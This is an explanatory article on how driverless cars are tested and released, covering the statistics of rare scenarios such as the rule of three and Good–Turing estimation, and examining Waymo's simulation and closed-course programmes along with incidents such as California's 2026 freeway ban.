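# Rare scenarios in autonomous driving and the gap between testing and deployment

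## How driverless cars are tested and released, and what the gap is

A driverless car carries passengers or goods with nobody at the wheel. The hardware and software that drive it make up an automated driving system (ADS), which does all the driving within set conditions, with no human ready to take over. These conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the maker designed the system and in which regulators let it drive. By late 2026 companies were running thousands of these cars as taxis, mostly in the United States and China.

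Companies test driverless cars heavily in simulators, on private tracks and on public roads with an employee at the wheel before releasing them without a driver. Once released, the cars meet situations that the tests missed or underweighted. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest American driverless ride service, drove its cars on California freeways for years before offering the public freeway rides in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). A year later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they kept entering closed construction zones.

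### What the system does

Engineers usually divide an ADS into perception, prediction and planning. Perception turns raw signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of what surrounds the car, such as a cyclist eight metres ahead, a kerb and a red traffic light. Prediction estimates the likely paths of each moving object over the next few seconds. For example, the cyclist will probably carry straight on but may swerve around a parked van. Planning chooses the car's path and speed, and ordinary control software converts that choice into steering and braking.

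The perception software consists largely of neural networks, which engineers train on recorded scenes with the objects already marked. They also train most prediction software, using recordings of how traffic moved. Programmers long wrote planning software by hand, as rules plus a score that weighs progress against comfort and risk, but companies now train much of it too. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), the Chinese operator's results for the third quarter of 2026, describes one way to do this. A first round of training builds basic driving skill. Then, in reinforcement learning, the software repeatedly drives simulated scenes and adjusts its decisions according to how they turn out. The company tells investors that only this later stage can get past the limits of human driving data and deal with rare dangers. That may be right, but the software can practise only on scenes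 the simulator can produce.

A trained network has no specific code for a sofa in the road, so its response depends on its training data. Recorded driving contains few sofas because they are rare on the road. Handwritten rules cover a sofa only if a programmer thought of it. Either way, the car can fail even when every sensor works and every program runs as written, because the design does not cover the situation. Safety engineers call this kind of hazard a functional insufficiency.

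### Assistance, testing and driverless service

Most automation sold to private buyers is driver assistance. The software steers and brakes, while a human watches the road and remains the driver. During ADS testing, by contrast, the system does the whole driving task, and a safety driver, usually a trained employee, sits at the wheel to catch its mistakes. A disengagement is a switch from automated to human control during such testing, either because the system failed or because the safety driver judged it necessary.

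In driverless service, nobody in the car can take over. The industry uses the term "rider-only miles" for miles driven without a human driver or safety driver in the vehicle. A car that gets stuck can contact remote assistance, people elsewhere who respond to its queries or suggest a path but don't steer it continuously. If the car cannot continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Despite the name, this condition can still create risk, since a car that has stopped in front of an ambulance may well meet the definition.

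A single company can work in all these modes. Tesla sells driver assistance to the public, opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and began running some of those taxis unsupervised in January 2026. Pooling the miles from these modes would be a mistake, because a safety driver corrects failures that might have caused crashes in an empty car. A million supervised miles without a crash is therefore evidence about the software and the human together.

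### From recorded drives to driverless miles

Before releasing a driverless car, a company usually starts by recording drives around a city with people at the wheel. Its engineers run each new version of the software on the recordings and compare its choices with the human driver's. In simulation, engineers can also alter a recorded scene or build a new one, for example by making a cyclist swerve later or a van pull out, and run thousands of variants without risk to anyone. Closed-course testing uses a real car, with its tyres and brakes, on a private track, where staff use dummies, props and professional drivers to stage encounters too dangerous to try among the public.

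Companies next test on public roads, first with a safety driver and then without one. They commonly limit the driverless stage at first, to their own employees as passengers or to a few neighbourhoods, and then widen it. Paoletto describes Waymo following a similar sequence when it expands, with closed-course trials and phased road testing.

The stages supply different kinds of evidence, and companies use all of them. When Waymo (2023) reported on its first million rider-only miles, it also presented its studies of collision avoidance and its reconstructions of real fatal crashes, which test in simulation how its software would have handled the moments before each death. The road miles alone would have been weak evidence, because they included only two collisions of the kind that people would normally report to the police, far too few to support conclusions about fatal ones.

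The decision to release rests on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. On its public data page, Waymo separates the safety case from its crash statistics, which it calls "retrospective validation" of how the cars have performed. This separation is sensible, but it means that the detailed numbers the public can download describe what happened after release, while a forecast of how often the cars will fail belongs in the safety case.

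A company also has to decide again whether to release its cars with each software version, new city or new type of road, and it can go back from driverless service to supervised testing. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that after California's order, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides in its other freeway markets too, and kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

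### The long tail and the deployment gap

Most driving is repetitive, and an ADS that has handled ten thousand ordinary left turns will probably handle the next one. It may not handle a rare event, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a sofa lying across the middle lane. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol ran a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, with patrol cars driving ahead of the traffic to hold it back. A Waymo tried to pass the patrol cars. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down. Many people have never seen a traffic break, but most would guess that they should not overtake the police.

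The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a real share of the risk on the road. Suppose, for example, that there are a thousand kinds of oddity and each turns up once in ten million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would wait about 830 years on average to meet a particular kind, but would meet an oddity of some kind roughly every ten months. A fleet driving four million miles a week, which Waymo had exceeded by early 2026, would meet about 400 oddities a week.

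The deployment gap is the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how it performs in use. One way to measure it is to compare the failure rate the company expected from its tests with the rate in the field, using the same definition of failure for both. Another is to calculate the share of field failures that happened in situations the tests did not include.

A little algebra connects them. Sort everything that a car can meet into kinds of situation. For each kind, let *r* be how often the car meets it per million miles and *p* the probability that the car fails when it does. The field failure rate, *F*, is the sum of *r* × *p* over every kind of situation there is. The expected rate, *E*, is the sum of the company's estimates of *r* × *p*, but only over the kinds that its tests contained. So:

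*F* − *E* = (estimation error on tested situations) + (failures in untested situations)

Suppose a company expects one failure per million miles, but its fleet then has 30 in ten million miles, or three per million. If 18 of the 30 happened in situations that no test contained, the untested share is 60 percent. Of the excess of two failures per million miles, 1.8 come from situations missing from the tests and 0.2 from tests that were too easy or from underestimates of how often a situation occurs. These two parts need different remedies, since making the existing tests more realistic would not reduce the 1.8. A careful company will add an allowance to *E* for whatever it has failed to think of, but the size of that allowance is a guess.

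It can be hard to decide whether a test contained a situation, because the answer depends on how narrowly situations are defined. In June 2026 Waymo filed a recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. It resumed freeway service later in the year, and on 5 November three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. If all closed freeway work zones count as one kind of situation, the company had known about it for months, and the failure was a bad estimate about a familiar situation. If every arrangement of cones, signs and lane markings counts as its own kind, the Burlingame closure may have been new, in which case the failure was a gap in the tests.

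### What outsiders can see

Companies rarely publish the failure rate they expected, so outsiders cannot calculate the gap directly and instead infer it from three public records.

Disengagement reports, which California collected from companies testing on its roads, count the times a human took over during testing. Crash reports come mostly from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. Since 2021 it has required companies to report collisions in which an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, and the order covers some driver assistance systems as well as driverless cars, as thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* explains. A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. For an ADS, the remedy is usually a software update, which may not require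 a workshop visit. Recall filings are few, but they describe how a failure happened, so they are the most likely place to learn whether the company had failed to anticipate a situation.

Waymo calculates that through June 2026 its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. This figure does not measure the gap between testing and deployment, because it compares the cars with human drivers rather than with their own test results. A system could be much safer than human drivers and still fail more often than its makers predicted, or in ways they had never tested.

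Some failures also barely show up in the crash data. A driverless Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such delays rarely enter the federal reports because the reporting order is about collisions, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev.

### How much driverless driving there is

Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and operated in 15 American cities in October 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). That month it had about 4,000 cars and reportedly wanted 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Waymo counts 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, and its autonomous total had passed 300 million miles by late October (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*).

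That experience is narrower than the number of cities implies. Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles supplied 89 percent of the rider-only miles through June, and Austin and Atlanta supplied the rest. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the cars have had little practice driving in it.

The Chinese services are of a similar size, but their figures are harder to compare. Apollo Go, owned by the search company Baidu, had reached 30 cities by October 2026 and had driven more than 390 million autonomous kilometres (about 240 million miles) by the end of that month, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. That total may include trips with someone in the driver's seat, so it may not be comparable with Waymo's rider-only miles. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in more than 60 cities across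 13 countries at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026).

No other physical task that people have handed to AI has a public record of this size, partly because robotaxis make their mistakes on public streets, where strangers can film them. A warehouse robot that drops a box does so on private property, in front of its owner's employees. The clip of the Interstate 280 traffic break was circulating widely before California's order became public. Permits, mandatory crash reports and recalls add to the record. Police have also recorded human crashes for decades, so driverless cars' failures can be counted per mile and compared with the rate for human drivers.

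Much more safety data is available for the United States than for China. NHTSA publishes its crash reports, and Waymo lists the report numbers behind its statistics so that other researchers can repeat the calculations. For Apollo Go, 杨 gives the kilometres driven and describes the safety record as "excellent", but does not give the number of crashes.

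## Why test miles say little about rare events

Inferring safety from miles driven requires a model of how failures occur. Analysts usually choose a Poisson process, which assumes that failures of a given kind happen independently and at a constant average rate per mile. If that rate is *λ*, a fleet that drives *N* miles will have *λN* failures on average, and the chance that it has none is e^(−*λN*).

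A fleet can have a clean record even if its failure rate is quite high. If it fails once per million miles on average, it has a 37 percent chance of driving a particular million miles without a failure.

### The rule of three

A fleet that drives *N* miles without an event may still have a true event rate above zero. If events occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per mile, the probability of seeing none in *N* miles is e^(−*λN*). The usual 95 percent upper bound on the rate is the value of *λ* at which this probability equals 5 percent. Setting e^(−*λN*) = 0.05 gives *λN* = ln 20, or about 2.996, so the bound is about 3/*N*, a result known as the rule of three. A million miles without an event therefore support a claim, with 95 percent confidence, of at most about three events per million miles. Supporting a rate ten times lower takes ten times the distance.

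*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

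That is the easiest case, because it assumes that no one dies during the test. If one person dies, the bound rises from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*, and the required distance grows to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a car must drive to show that it is safer than human drivers, with an 80 percent chance that the test detects the difference. The distance is 11 billion miles if the car is 20 percent safer and 215 billion if it is 5 percent safer.

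More common events require much less driving to measure. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, and a company could show that its cars match that rate with 3.9 million injury-free miles, or about two months of driving for the same hundred cars. Road tests can therefore provide useful evidence about ordinary collisions but almost none about deaths. A million miles without a death, the distance Waymo reported on in 2023, shows only that the death rate is no higher than 300 per 100 million miles, about 275 times the human rate.

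Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 nearly equal the 275 million, and at four million miles a week its cars could cover the difference within a week. But Waymo drove those miles in driverless service, after the release decisions that such evidence was supposed to inform. The required mileage also depends on the human death rate, which fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. That national average includes motorcyclists, who die far more often, so leaving them out would lower the human rate and lengthen the test.

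### What a new software release does to the count

The rate *λ* applies to only one version of the software on one mix of roads. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that test miles support a reliability claim only for the version that drove them, and that each version needs some road testing of its own. Suppose a company drives 275 million miles without a death but spreads them evenly over ten releases. The newest release has driven only 27.5 million miles, enough to support a claim that its death rate is below about 11 per 100 million miles, which is ten times the human rate.

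Discarding all the earlier miles seems too strict, since a new version usually keeps much of what the old one could do. But pooling the miles means assuming that no release made the car worse, which is hard to check by driving. A new flaw that kills someone once per 50 million miles would by itself cause deaths at nearly twice the human rate, yet it would have a 90 percent chance of causing no deaths in five million miles of testing.

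Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) tried two ways around the problem in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. One was to fit a trend to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, recorded while the company kept updating its software. A trend can describe average progress, but an individual release can still be worse than the one before it, so *Safety Case Templates* rejects trend predictions as sufficient support for a claim.

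The other was conservative Bayesian inference. Before any road testing, an assessor states how confident they are that the car meets its target. The method then takes the least favourable conclusion from all the starting beliefs consistent with that statement. Strong prior confidence can reduce the required distance to something feasible, but if that confidence is poorly supported, so is the result. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes later work that uses the method to carry safe miles across a software change, provided that the assessor can justify assumptions about improvement.

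In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) doubt that any company could afford to repeat a full road-testing campaign before each update. They propose that companies deploy when they reasonably expect the cars to be safe, then reduce the remaining uncertainty by monitoring the cars in service, including their near misses. This is more realistic than waiting for billions of test miles, but it means that part of the safety testing happens on public roads after release.

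### What testing could have shown Cruise

In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the same software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations before assessing the risk.

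Taking both ends of Cruise's range as given, the Poisson model shows what a test programme could have found:

| | One per 10 million miles | One per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of meeting one in 1 million test miles | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Test miles for a 95% chance of meeting one | 30 million | 300 million |
| Average wait for a fleet driving 5 million miles a week | 2 weeks | 20 weeks |
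| Average number a year for that fleet | 26 | 2.6 |

A million test miles without a collision would barely have changed an engineer's estimate of whether the software contained a flaw of this kind. Suppose the engineer began with even odds that it contained one causing one such collision per 10 million miles. After a million miles without one, the probability of the flaw would fall from 50 percent to 47.5 percent. If the flaw caused a collision only once per 100 million miles, the probability would fall to 49.7 percent. If that rarer flaw did exist, the fleet in the table would probably have a collision caused by it within months of release. This would be true even if the test roads were no easier than the service roads, because the fleet drives much further than the test cars did.

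Cruise's range spans a factor of ten, which is much narrower than one event alone would support. One event in *N* miles gives a 95 percent interval for the event rate of about 0.025/*N* to 5.6/*N*, a factor of more than 200. Cruise could be more precise only by relying on its older data and simulations. It also made the estimate after the crash, when its engineers knew which situation to search for. To make it beforehand, they would have had to think of a pedestrian lying low in front of the car after a collision involving another vehicle.

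### Many kinds of rare event

The calculation so far covers one kind of event at a time. A company can fix the flaw behind a particular crash, so its future safety also depends on how many other kinds of event it has yet to encounter. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, explained why using two hypothetical worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. One world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The other has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles.

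If a company drives a billion test miles and fixes every kind of surprise it meets, the benefit depends on how many kinds there are. With 100 kinds, it meets each about ten times and, with luck, fixes them all. With 100,000 kinds, it meets only about 1 percent of them, and fixing those lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

A billion miles produce about 1,000 surprises whether there are 100 kinds or 100,000, so the company cannot use the failure rate before the fixes to distinguish the two cases. Repetition in the log is a useful clue. If there are 100 kinds, the same ones keep recurring, whereas if there are 100,000, about 990 kinds will appear exactly once.

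Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Their estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of an unseen kind is remarkably simple:

unseen share ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

For Koopman's crowded world this gives 990/1,000, or 99 percent, which is correct. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) explains why the formula works. Let kind *i* make up a share *p*ᵢ of all surprises. After *n* surprises, the chance that kind *i* is still missing is about e^(−*np*ᵢ), so the expected unseen share is the sum of *p*ᵢe^(−*np*ᵢ) over all kinds. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is the sum of *np*ᵢe^(−*np*ᵢ), which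 is *n* times as large. Dividing the number of kinds seen once by *n* therefore estimates the unseen share, even if the analyst doesn't know how many kinds exist.

The analyst must decide what counts as a kind. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) divided recordings from wearable motion sensors at several levels of detail. Sorting by activity gave 14 kinds, adding the tilt of the body gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Each step raised the share of activity that fell into thinly covered kinds. With a still finer division, about 95 percent of activity fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. A driving company must likewise decide how finely to divide closed work zones, and a coarse list will make its coverage look better.

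A company that keeps checking its estimate may also stop testing when the estimate happens to be low by chance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised an upper bound on the probability of an unseen kind of failure that remains valid however often the tester checks it. They tested it on software-writing agents, whose recorded failures they sorted into 538 categories. At the start, about 15 percent of sessions would produce an unseen kind of failure. Certifying that this figure had dropped below 10 percent took about 3,000 sessions on average, and a driving company would want a far lower figure.

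### How fast the surprises run out

All the surprises in each of Koopman's worlds are equally rare, which is artificial. A more natural assumption is a power law, in which the rate of the *i*th most frequent kind of surprise is proportional to *i*^(−*a*), where *a* is greater than 1. If *a* is 2, the tenth kind is a hundredth as common as the first, and the hundredth kind is a ten-thousandth as common.

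After *n* observations, a fleet has probably seen the kinds of event whose share is well above 1/*n* and missed most of those well below it. The boundary falls where *i*^(−*a*) is about 1/*n*, at a rank of about *n*^(1/*a*). The combined share of all kinds beyond that rank is proportional to the rank raised to the power 1 − *a*. Substituting *n*^(1/*a*) for the rank shows that the unseen share falls as *n*^(−(1 − 1/*a*)).

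| Exponent *a* | Reduction in unseen share from 100 times the miles | Increase in miles for a tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22-fold | 32-fold |
| 2 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 1.5 | 4.6-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 1.2 | 2.2-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

With *a* = 2, a company that has driven a million miles must drive 100 million to cut its surprises per mile tenfold, and ten billion to cut them tenfold again. The early reductions take far fewer miles and may mislead people about what further driving will achieve.

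As a fleet grows, the public can see more surprises each week even though each mile is less likely to produce one. Suppose a fleet's total distance and weekly distance both increase tenfold. With *a* = 2, surprises per mile fall by a factor of about 3.2, but the extra driving means that the weekly number of surprises rises by a factor of about 3.2.

An operator could estimate *a* from its own logs. According to Ben-Hamou and colleagues, the fraction of observed kinds that have been seen only once settles towards an index *α*. *Consistent estimation of the missing mass for feature models* (2019) relates that index to the ranking, so *a* equals 1/*α*. If half the kinds in a log have appeared only once, *a* is about 2. Doubling the miles should then increase the number of kinds by about 41 percent. If the number keeps growing faster than that, the tail is heavier than the operator thought.

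These estimates depend on the power law continuing beyond the data. *Consistent estimation* proves for a related model that, with no assumption about the tail, no estimator of the unseen share is guaranteed to have a relative error that shrinks to zero as observations accumulate. Under a power law, the Good–Turing estimate's relative error does shrink to zero, but slowly. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) gives the rate as roughly *n*^(−*α*/2). With *a* = 2, which makes *α* = 1/2, cutting the relative error tenfold takes ten thousand times as many observations.

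Koopman argues in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if driving has a heavy tail of rare events, a company that drives, waits for failures and fixes them might never reach acceptable safety this way. The cars would also have to recognise when they had met something new and stay safe while they worked out what to do. Whether driving has such a tail is uncertain, and Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on a 2018 slide.

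Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives a good reason to expect a long tail of rare events: many surprises are new combinations of ordinary things. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign will soon let go and cross. A road worker holding a stop sign on a pole wants the car to wait until the sign turns. The person, the pole and the sign are all familiar, but the right response depends on how they fit together. Twenty such details, each present or absent, make more than a million combinations. Many will be harmless or impossible, but a test programme cannot stage them all.

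### Why rare events are also hard to learn from

Rare events provide little data for training the software, as well as for statistics. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes how this weakens training. Engineers train a neural network on batches of examples. For each batch, they calculate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's internal settings to improve its score. If one example in a million involves danger, a batch of 1,000 has only about a 0.1 percent chance of containing one of these examples, so nearly all batches adjust the network without any information about danger.

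Let *ρ* be the share of examples that matter for safety. Liu and Feng prove that, under two conditions, the variance of the gradient estimated from all the data is at least 1/*ρ* times what it would be if the calculation ignored the ordinary examples. If *ρ* is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger. They say that ordinary examples in driving perception often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual rebalancing methods can handle ratios of less than a thousand to one. The problem gets worse as the car gets safer, because it produces fewer dangerous events to learn from.

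The size of the effect depends on the two conditions, which are hard to satisfy together. The first is that the gradients from ordinary examples average out to zero, meaning the network has nothing left to learn from ordinary driving. The second is that the squared size of a gradient doesn't depend on whether the example is dangerous. Liu and Feng expect the second condition to hold best at the beginning of training, but an untrained network has plenty to learn from ordinary driving, so its ordinary gradients won't average to zero. Once it has learned ordinary driving, those gradients may average close to zero, but each will probably be small too, which works against the second condition. Liu and Feng say that neither condition has to hold exactly, and the direction of the effect seems right. In most driving tasks, though, the factor is probably well below a million.

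Their suggested remedies include training mainly on the rare examples, building software that generalises better from few examples, and preventing dangerous situations from arising. An earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), adds that the network must be trained on near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as on crashes. Near misses are more common than crashes, which makes this easier. But engineers can give extra weight only to situations they have recorded or imagined, so this kind of training helps more with known dangers than with Koopman's unseen ones.

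Liu and Feng also argue that the problem comes from the rarity of events and that the shape of the tail is not essential to it. They are right about a single kind of event, since the rule of three does not depend on the tail's shape. But Koopman's example shows that the shape matters when there are many kinds of event. His two worlds start with the same rate of surprises, but a billion miles of testing and fixing nearly eliminates surprises in one and barely reduces them in the other.

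### Assumptions that could fail

The Poisson model assumes that failures are independent, but a citywide power cut can cause hundreds of cars to fail in the same hour. Counting each car as a separate observation would overstate the amount of evidence. The Good–Turing estimate also assumes independent observations, and fifty surprises at the same roadworks in one week are closer to one observation than to fifty.

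Test roads may differ from service roads. Li and colleagues show how to correct for this by giving extra weight to test cases that are more common in service than in the test. The tester must know how the mix of situations differs between the two, and every situation that occurs in service must have some chance of appearing in the test. If the test cars never drove in winter, for example, weighting can't make up for the missing data.

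The models also assume that a kind of situation is solved once the fleet has met it. Koopman warns that retraining may not fix the behaviour and that new situations keep appearing, which would make the power-law forecasts too optimistic. On the other hand, a car may handle a situation it has never met. For example, software that stops for any large object doesn't need to have been trained on sofas to stop for one. The failure rate from new situations can therefore be much lower than the unseen share, which measures how often the car meets something new. How much lower depends on how well the software generalises, which can't be determined by counting kinds of situations.

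The count also doesn't measure severity, so a scraped bumper and a death count the same. An unseen share of 0.1 percent might be reassuring if the remaining surprises cause awkward stops, but unacceptable if they kill people. Li and colleagues point out that no sampling method can put an upper bound on expected harm if an event too rare to detect can do unlimited damage.

Test records may also be too coarse. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that decides whether to let the car's planned movement go ahead, and that can either intervene needlessly or miss a real danger. In one of their invented examples, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", the two kinds can't be told apart. They find that even cautious analyses of such a log can produce dangerously optimistic claims about the software,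 so a company that wants to learn from its rare failures has to record what kind each one was.

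## What simulation and closed courses cover, and what they miss

Test cars would have to drive too many miles to meet rare events by chance, so companies also create these events in simulators and on private tracks. Engineers call each one a scenario, which consists of a stretch of road, the people and vehicles on it, and what they do over a few seconds. A situation that a car might meet once in 100 million miles takes seconds to simulate. But someone has to think of the scenario, build it realistically and decide what counts as passing.

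### How engineers build a test set

Many scenarios begin as recordings. Suppose a safety driver takes over from Waymo's software because a van is pulling out. The log shows how the driver braked, but Waymo wants to know what the software would have done. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company tests this. Engineers place a simulated car where the real one was just before the takeover, at the same speed and heading, and let the software continue driving using the recorded sensor data. They then check whether the simulated car's path overlaps with the recorded position of any other road user.

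Recorded traffic cannot react to the software being tested. If the software brakes harder than the human driver did, the car behind stays on its recorded path and passes through the simulated Waymo, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. Engineers then have to replace the recorded driver with a simulated one, and the result depends partly on how that driver is modeled. Waymo also uses simulation to estimate how often its software would have crashed over a large amount of driving, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Waymo considers neither simulation nor real driving sufficient on its own.

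Engineers can also vary a scenario by starting with a general description, such as a car pulling out of a driveway, and filling in different speeds, distances and obstructions to the view. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that Waymo runs a representative selection because there are too many combinations to test them all. In the driveway example, Waymo varies the parked vehicles that might hide the car but not the number of additional lanes, because the conflict happens in the nearest one. That seems reasonable, but every such choice is a guess about which details affect how the software behaves.

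Human crashes are another source of scenarios for simulation. In 2021 Waymo published a study of 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where it then ran a small driverless service. Of these, 20 involved a pedestrian or cyclist, according to Claims Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021). Engineers reconstructed crashes in simulation and replaced one human driver with Waymo's software. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports 91 simulations. In 52 of them, the software replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 82 percent of those crashes without hard braking or an urgent swerve, as 9to5Google reported, and it failed to avoid a crash or make it less severe only when another vehicle struck it from behind.

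A car that obeys the speed limit and stops at red lights avoids causing many of these crashes, which makes the perfect score in the first group less surprising. The study is good evidence that the software avoids common human mistakes, but much weaker evidence about mistakes that only software makes, because the test set includes only crashes that humans had.

On a closed course, staff stage the conflict with real vehicles. Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo's teams rehearse with one participant moving at a time, then mark the last point where the test car can brake and a line the others must not cross. Engineers then load the sensor recordings into the simulator and shift the other road users' positions or speeds, making the conflict tighter than anyone could safely stage. They build fully synthetic scenes for situations they cannot stage on a track, such as high-speed conflicts or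 encounters with light rail.

### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

By 2022 Waymo had used these methods to build more than 13,000 scenarios for its driverless services in San Francisco and central Phoenix. In each scenario, another road user does something surprising and the car has to respond. 48 percent of the scenarios involve a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist.

The pass mark comes from a model of a human driver who is sober and always watching the conflict, which no real driver manages all the time. The model also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever works best, whereas a person would have to choose before knowing the outcome. Kusano and colleagues sorted the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict. To pass, the software had to do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious injuries in every group, and it did. Scoring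 by group prevents good results with cars from hiding poor results with cyclists, although the software can still do worse than the model in a particular scenario.

The scenarios are not weighted by how often they happen on the road. Engineers also avoided adding many that the model driver would pass easily or could not survive, because these don't help distinguish good drivers from mediocre ones. Both choices make sense for comparing the software with a human standard, but because of them the score can't be converted into failures per mile. These tests therefore don't supply the expected failure rate *E* needed to calculate the deployment gap.

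Waymo checked the simulator by rerunning about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. To pass, the simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track did. The track tests could use only soft targets, such as dummy pedestrians and cyclists, because the test car had to be free to hit them. The check therefore provides little direct evidence of how well the simulator reproduces collisions between two cars.

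Waymo also measured directly what its test set lacked. Before the driverless launch, its engineers simulated what would have happened if safety drivers had not taken over. They reviewed 419 of the resulting collisions in which the car was responding to someone else, and checked whether the test set already included each situation. They found no match for 106 of them (25 percent), including 46 in which vehicles left parking spaces or driveways in ways the set did not cover. Waymo then added scenarios for the missing cases.

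Kusano and colleagues reasonably read this as confirmation that the set covered most conflicts. But the missing quarter is a large share for a company with more than ten years of road testing, and many of the situations in it were mundane. The result fits Koopman's point that familiar things combine in unfamiliar ways. Waymo would need to repeat the check on a new batch of collisions to learn how much the additions helped.

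The engineers had already tried to anticipate what would be new in the denser cities. Waymo's recordings showed eight to nine times as many pedestrians there as in Chandler. In San Francisco, the cars were 50 times as likely to pass more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds. The team therefore staged people breaking out of a crowd, scooter riders veering out of a crosswalk, and someone jumping from the back of a double-parked truck. Extending a test set this way is sensible, but it works best when an ordinary measurement, such as pedestrian density, indicates the danger.

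These results are for a service limited to streets with speed limits of up to 30 miles per hour. Waymo has since added freeways and many more cities. The closed freeway work zones that led to California's 2026 order would still fall largely outside this programme, which covers surprising behaviour by road users rather than hazards such as a row of cones. Waymo relies on other methods for such hazards, including simulated drives and hazard analysis.

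Regulators also have to decide which situations a company should be expected to cover. Under a proposed United Nations regulation, an active ADS "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To apply this rule, *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) uses driving data to identify the foreseeable scenarios, then simulates a skilled and attentive driver to estimate which collisions such a person could avoid. This method would make the rule much easier to test against, but it could also leave a company with little obligation to prepare for situations too rare to appear in the data.

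### Coverage, fidelity and specification

If a test set leaves out a driveway manoeuvre, it has a gap in coverage. If a scenario is in the set but its simulated sensors or road users behave differently from real ones, the problem is fidelity. Even a realistic scenario may fail to expose a fault if nobody has written down what the car should do in it, which is a problem of specification. Adding more scenarios fixes only gaps in coverage.

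Sensor fidelity matters most when the car has little time to react. A simulator that gives the planning software the position of every object will miss any failure that starts with a late or mistaken detection. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests therefore use recorded sensor data, including its noise, where possible. They also add realistic computing delays, because the software would otherwise finish sooner in the simulator than it does in the car.

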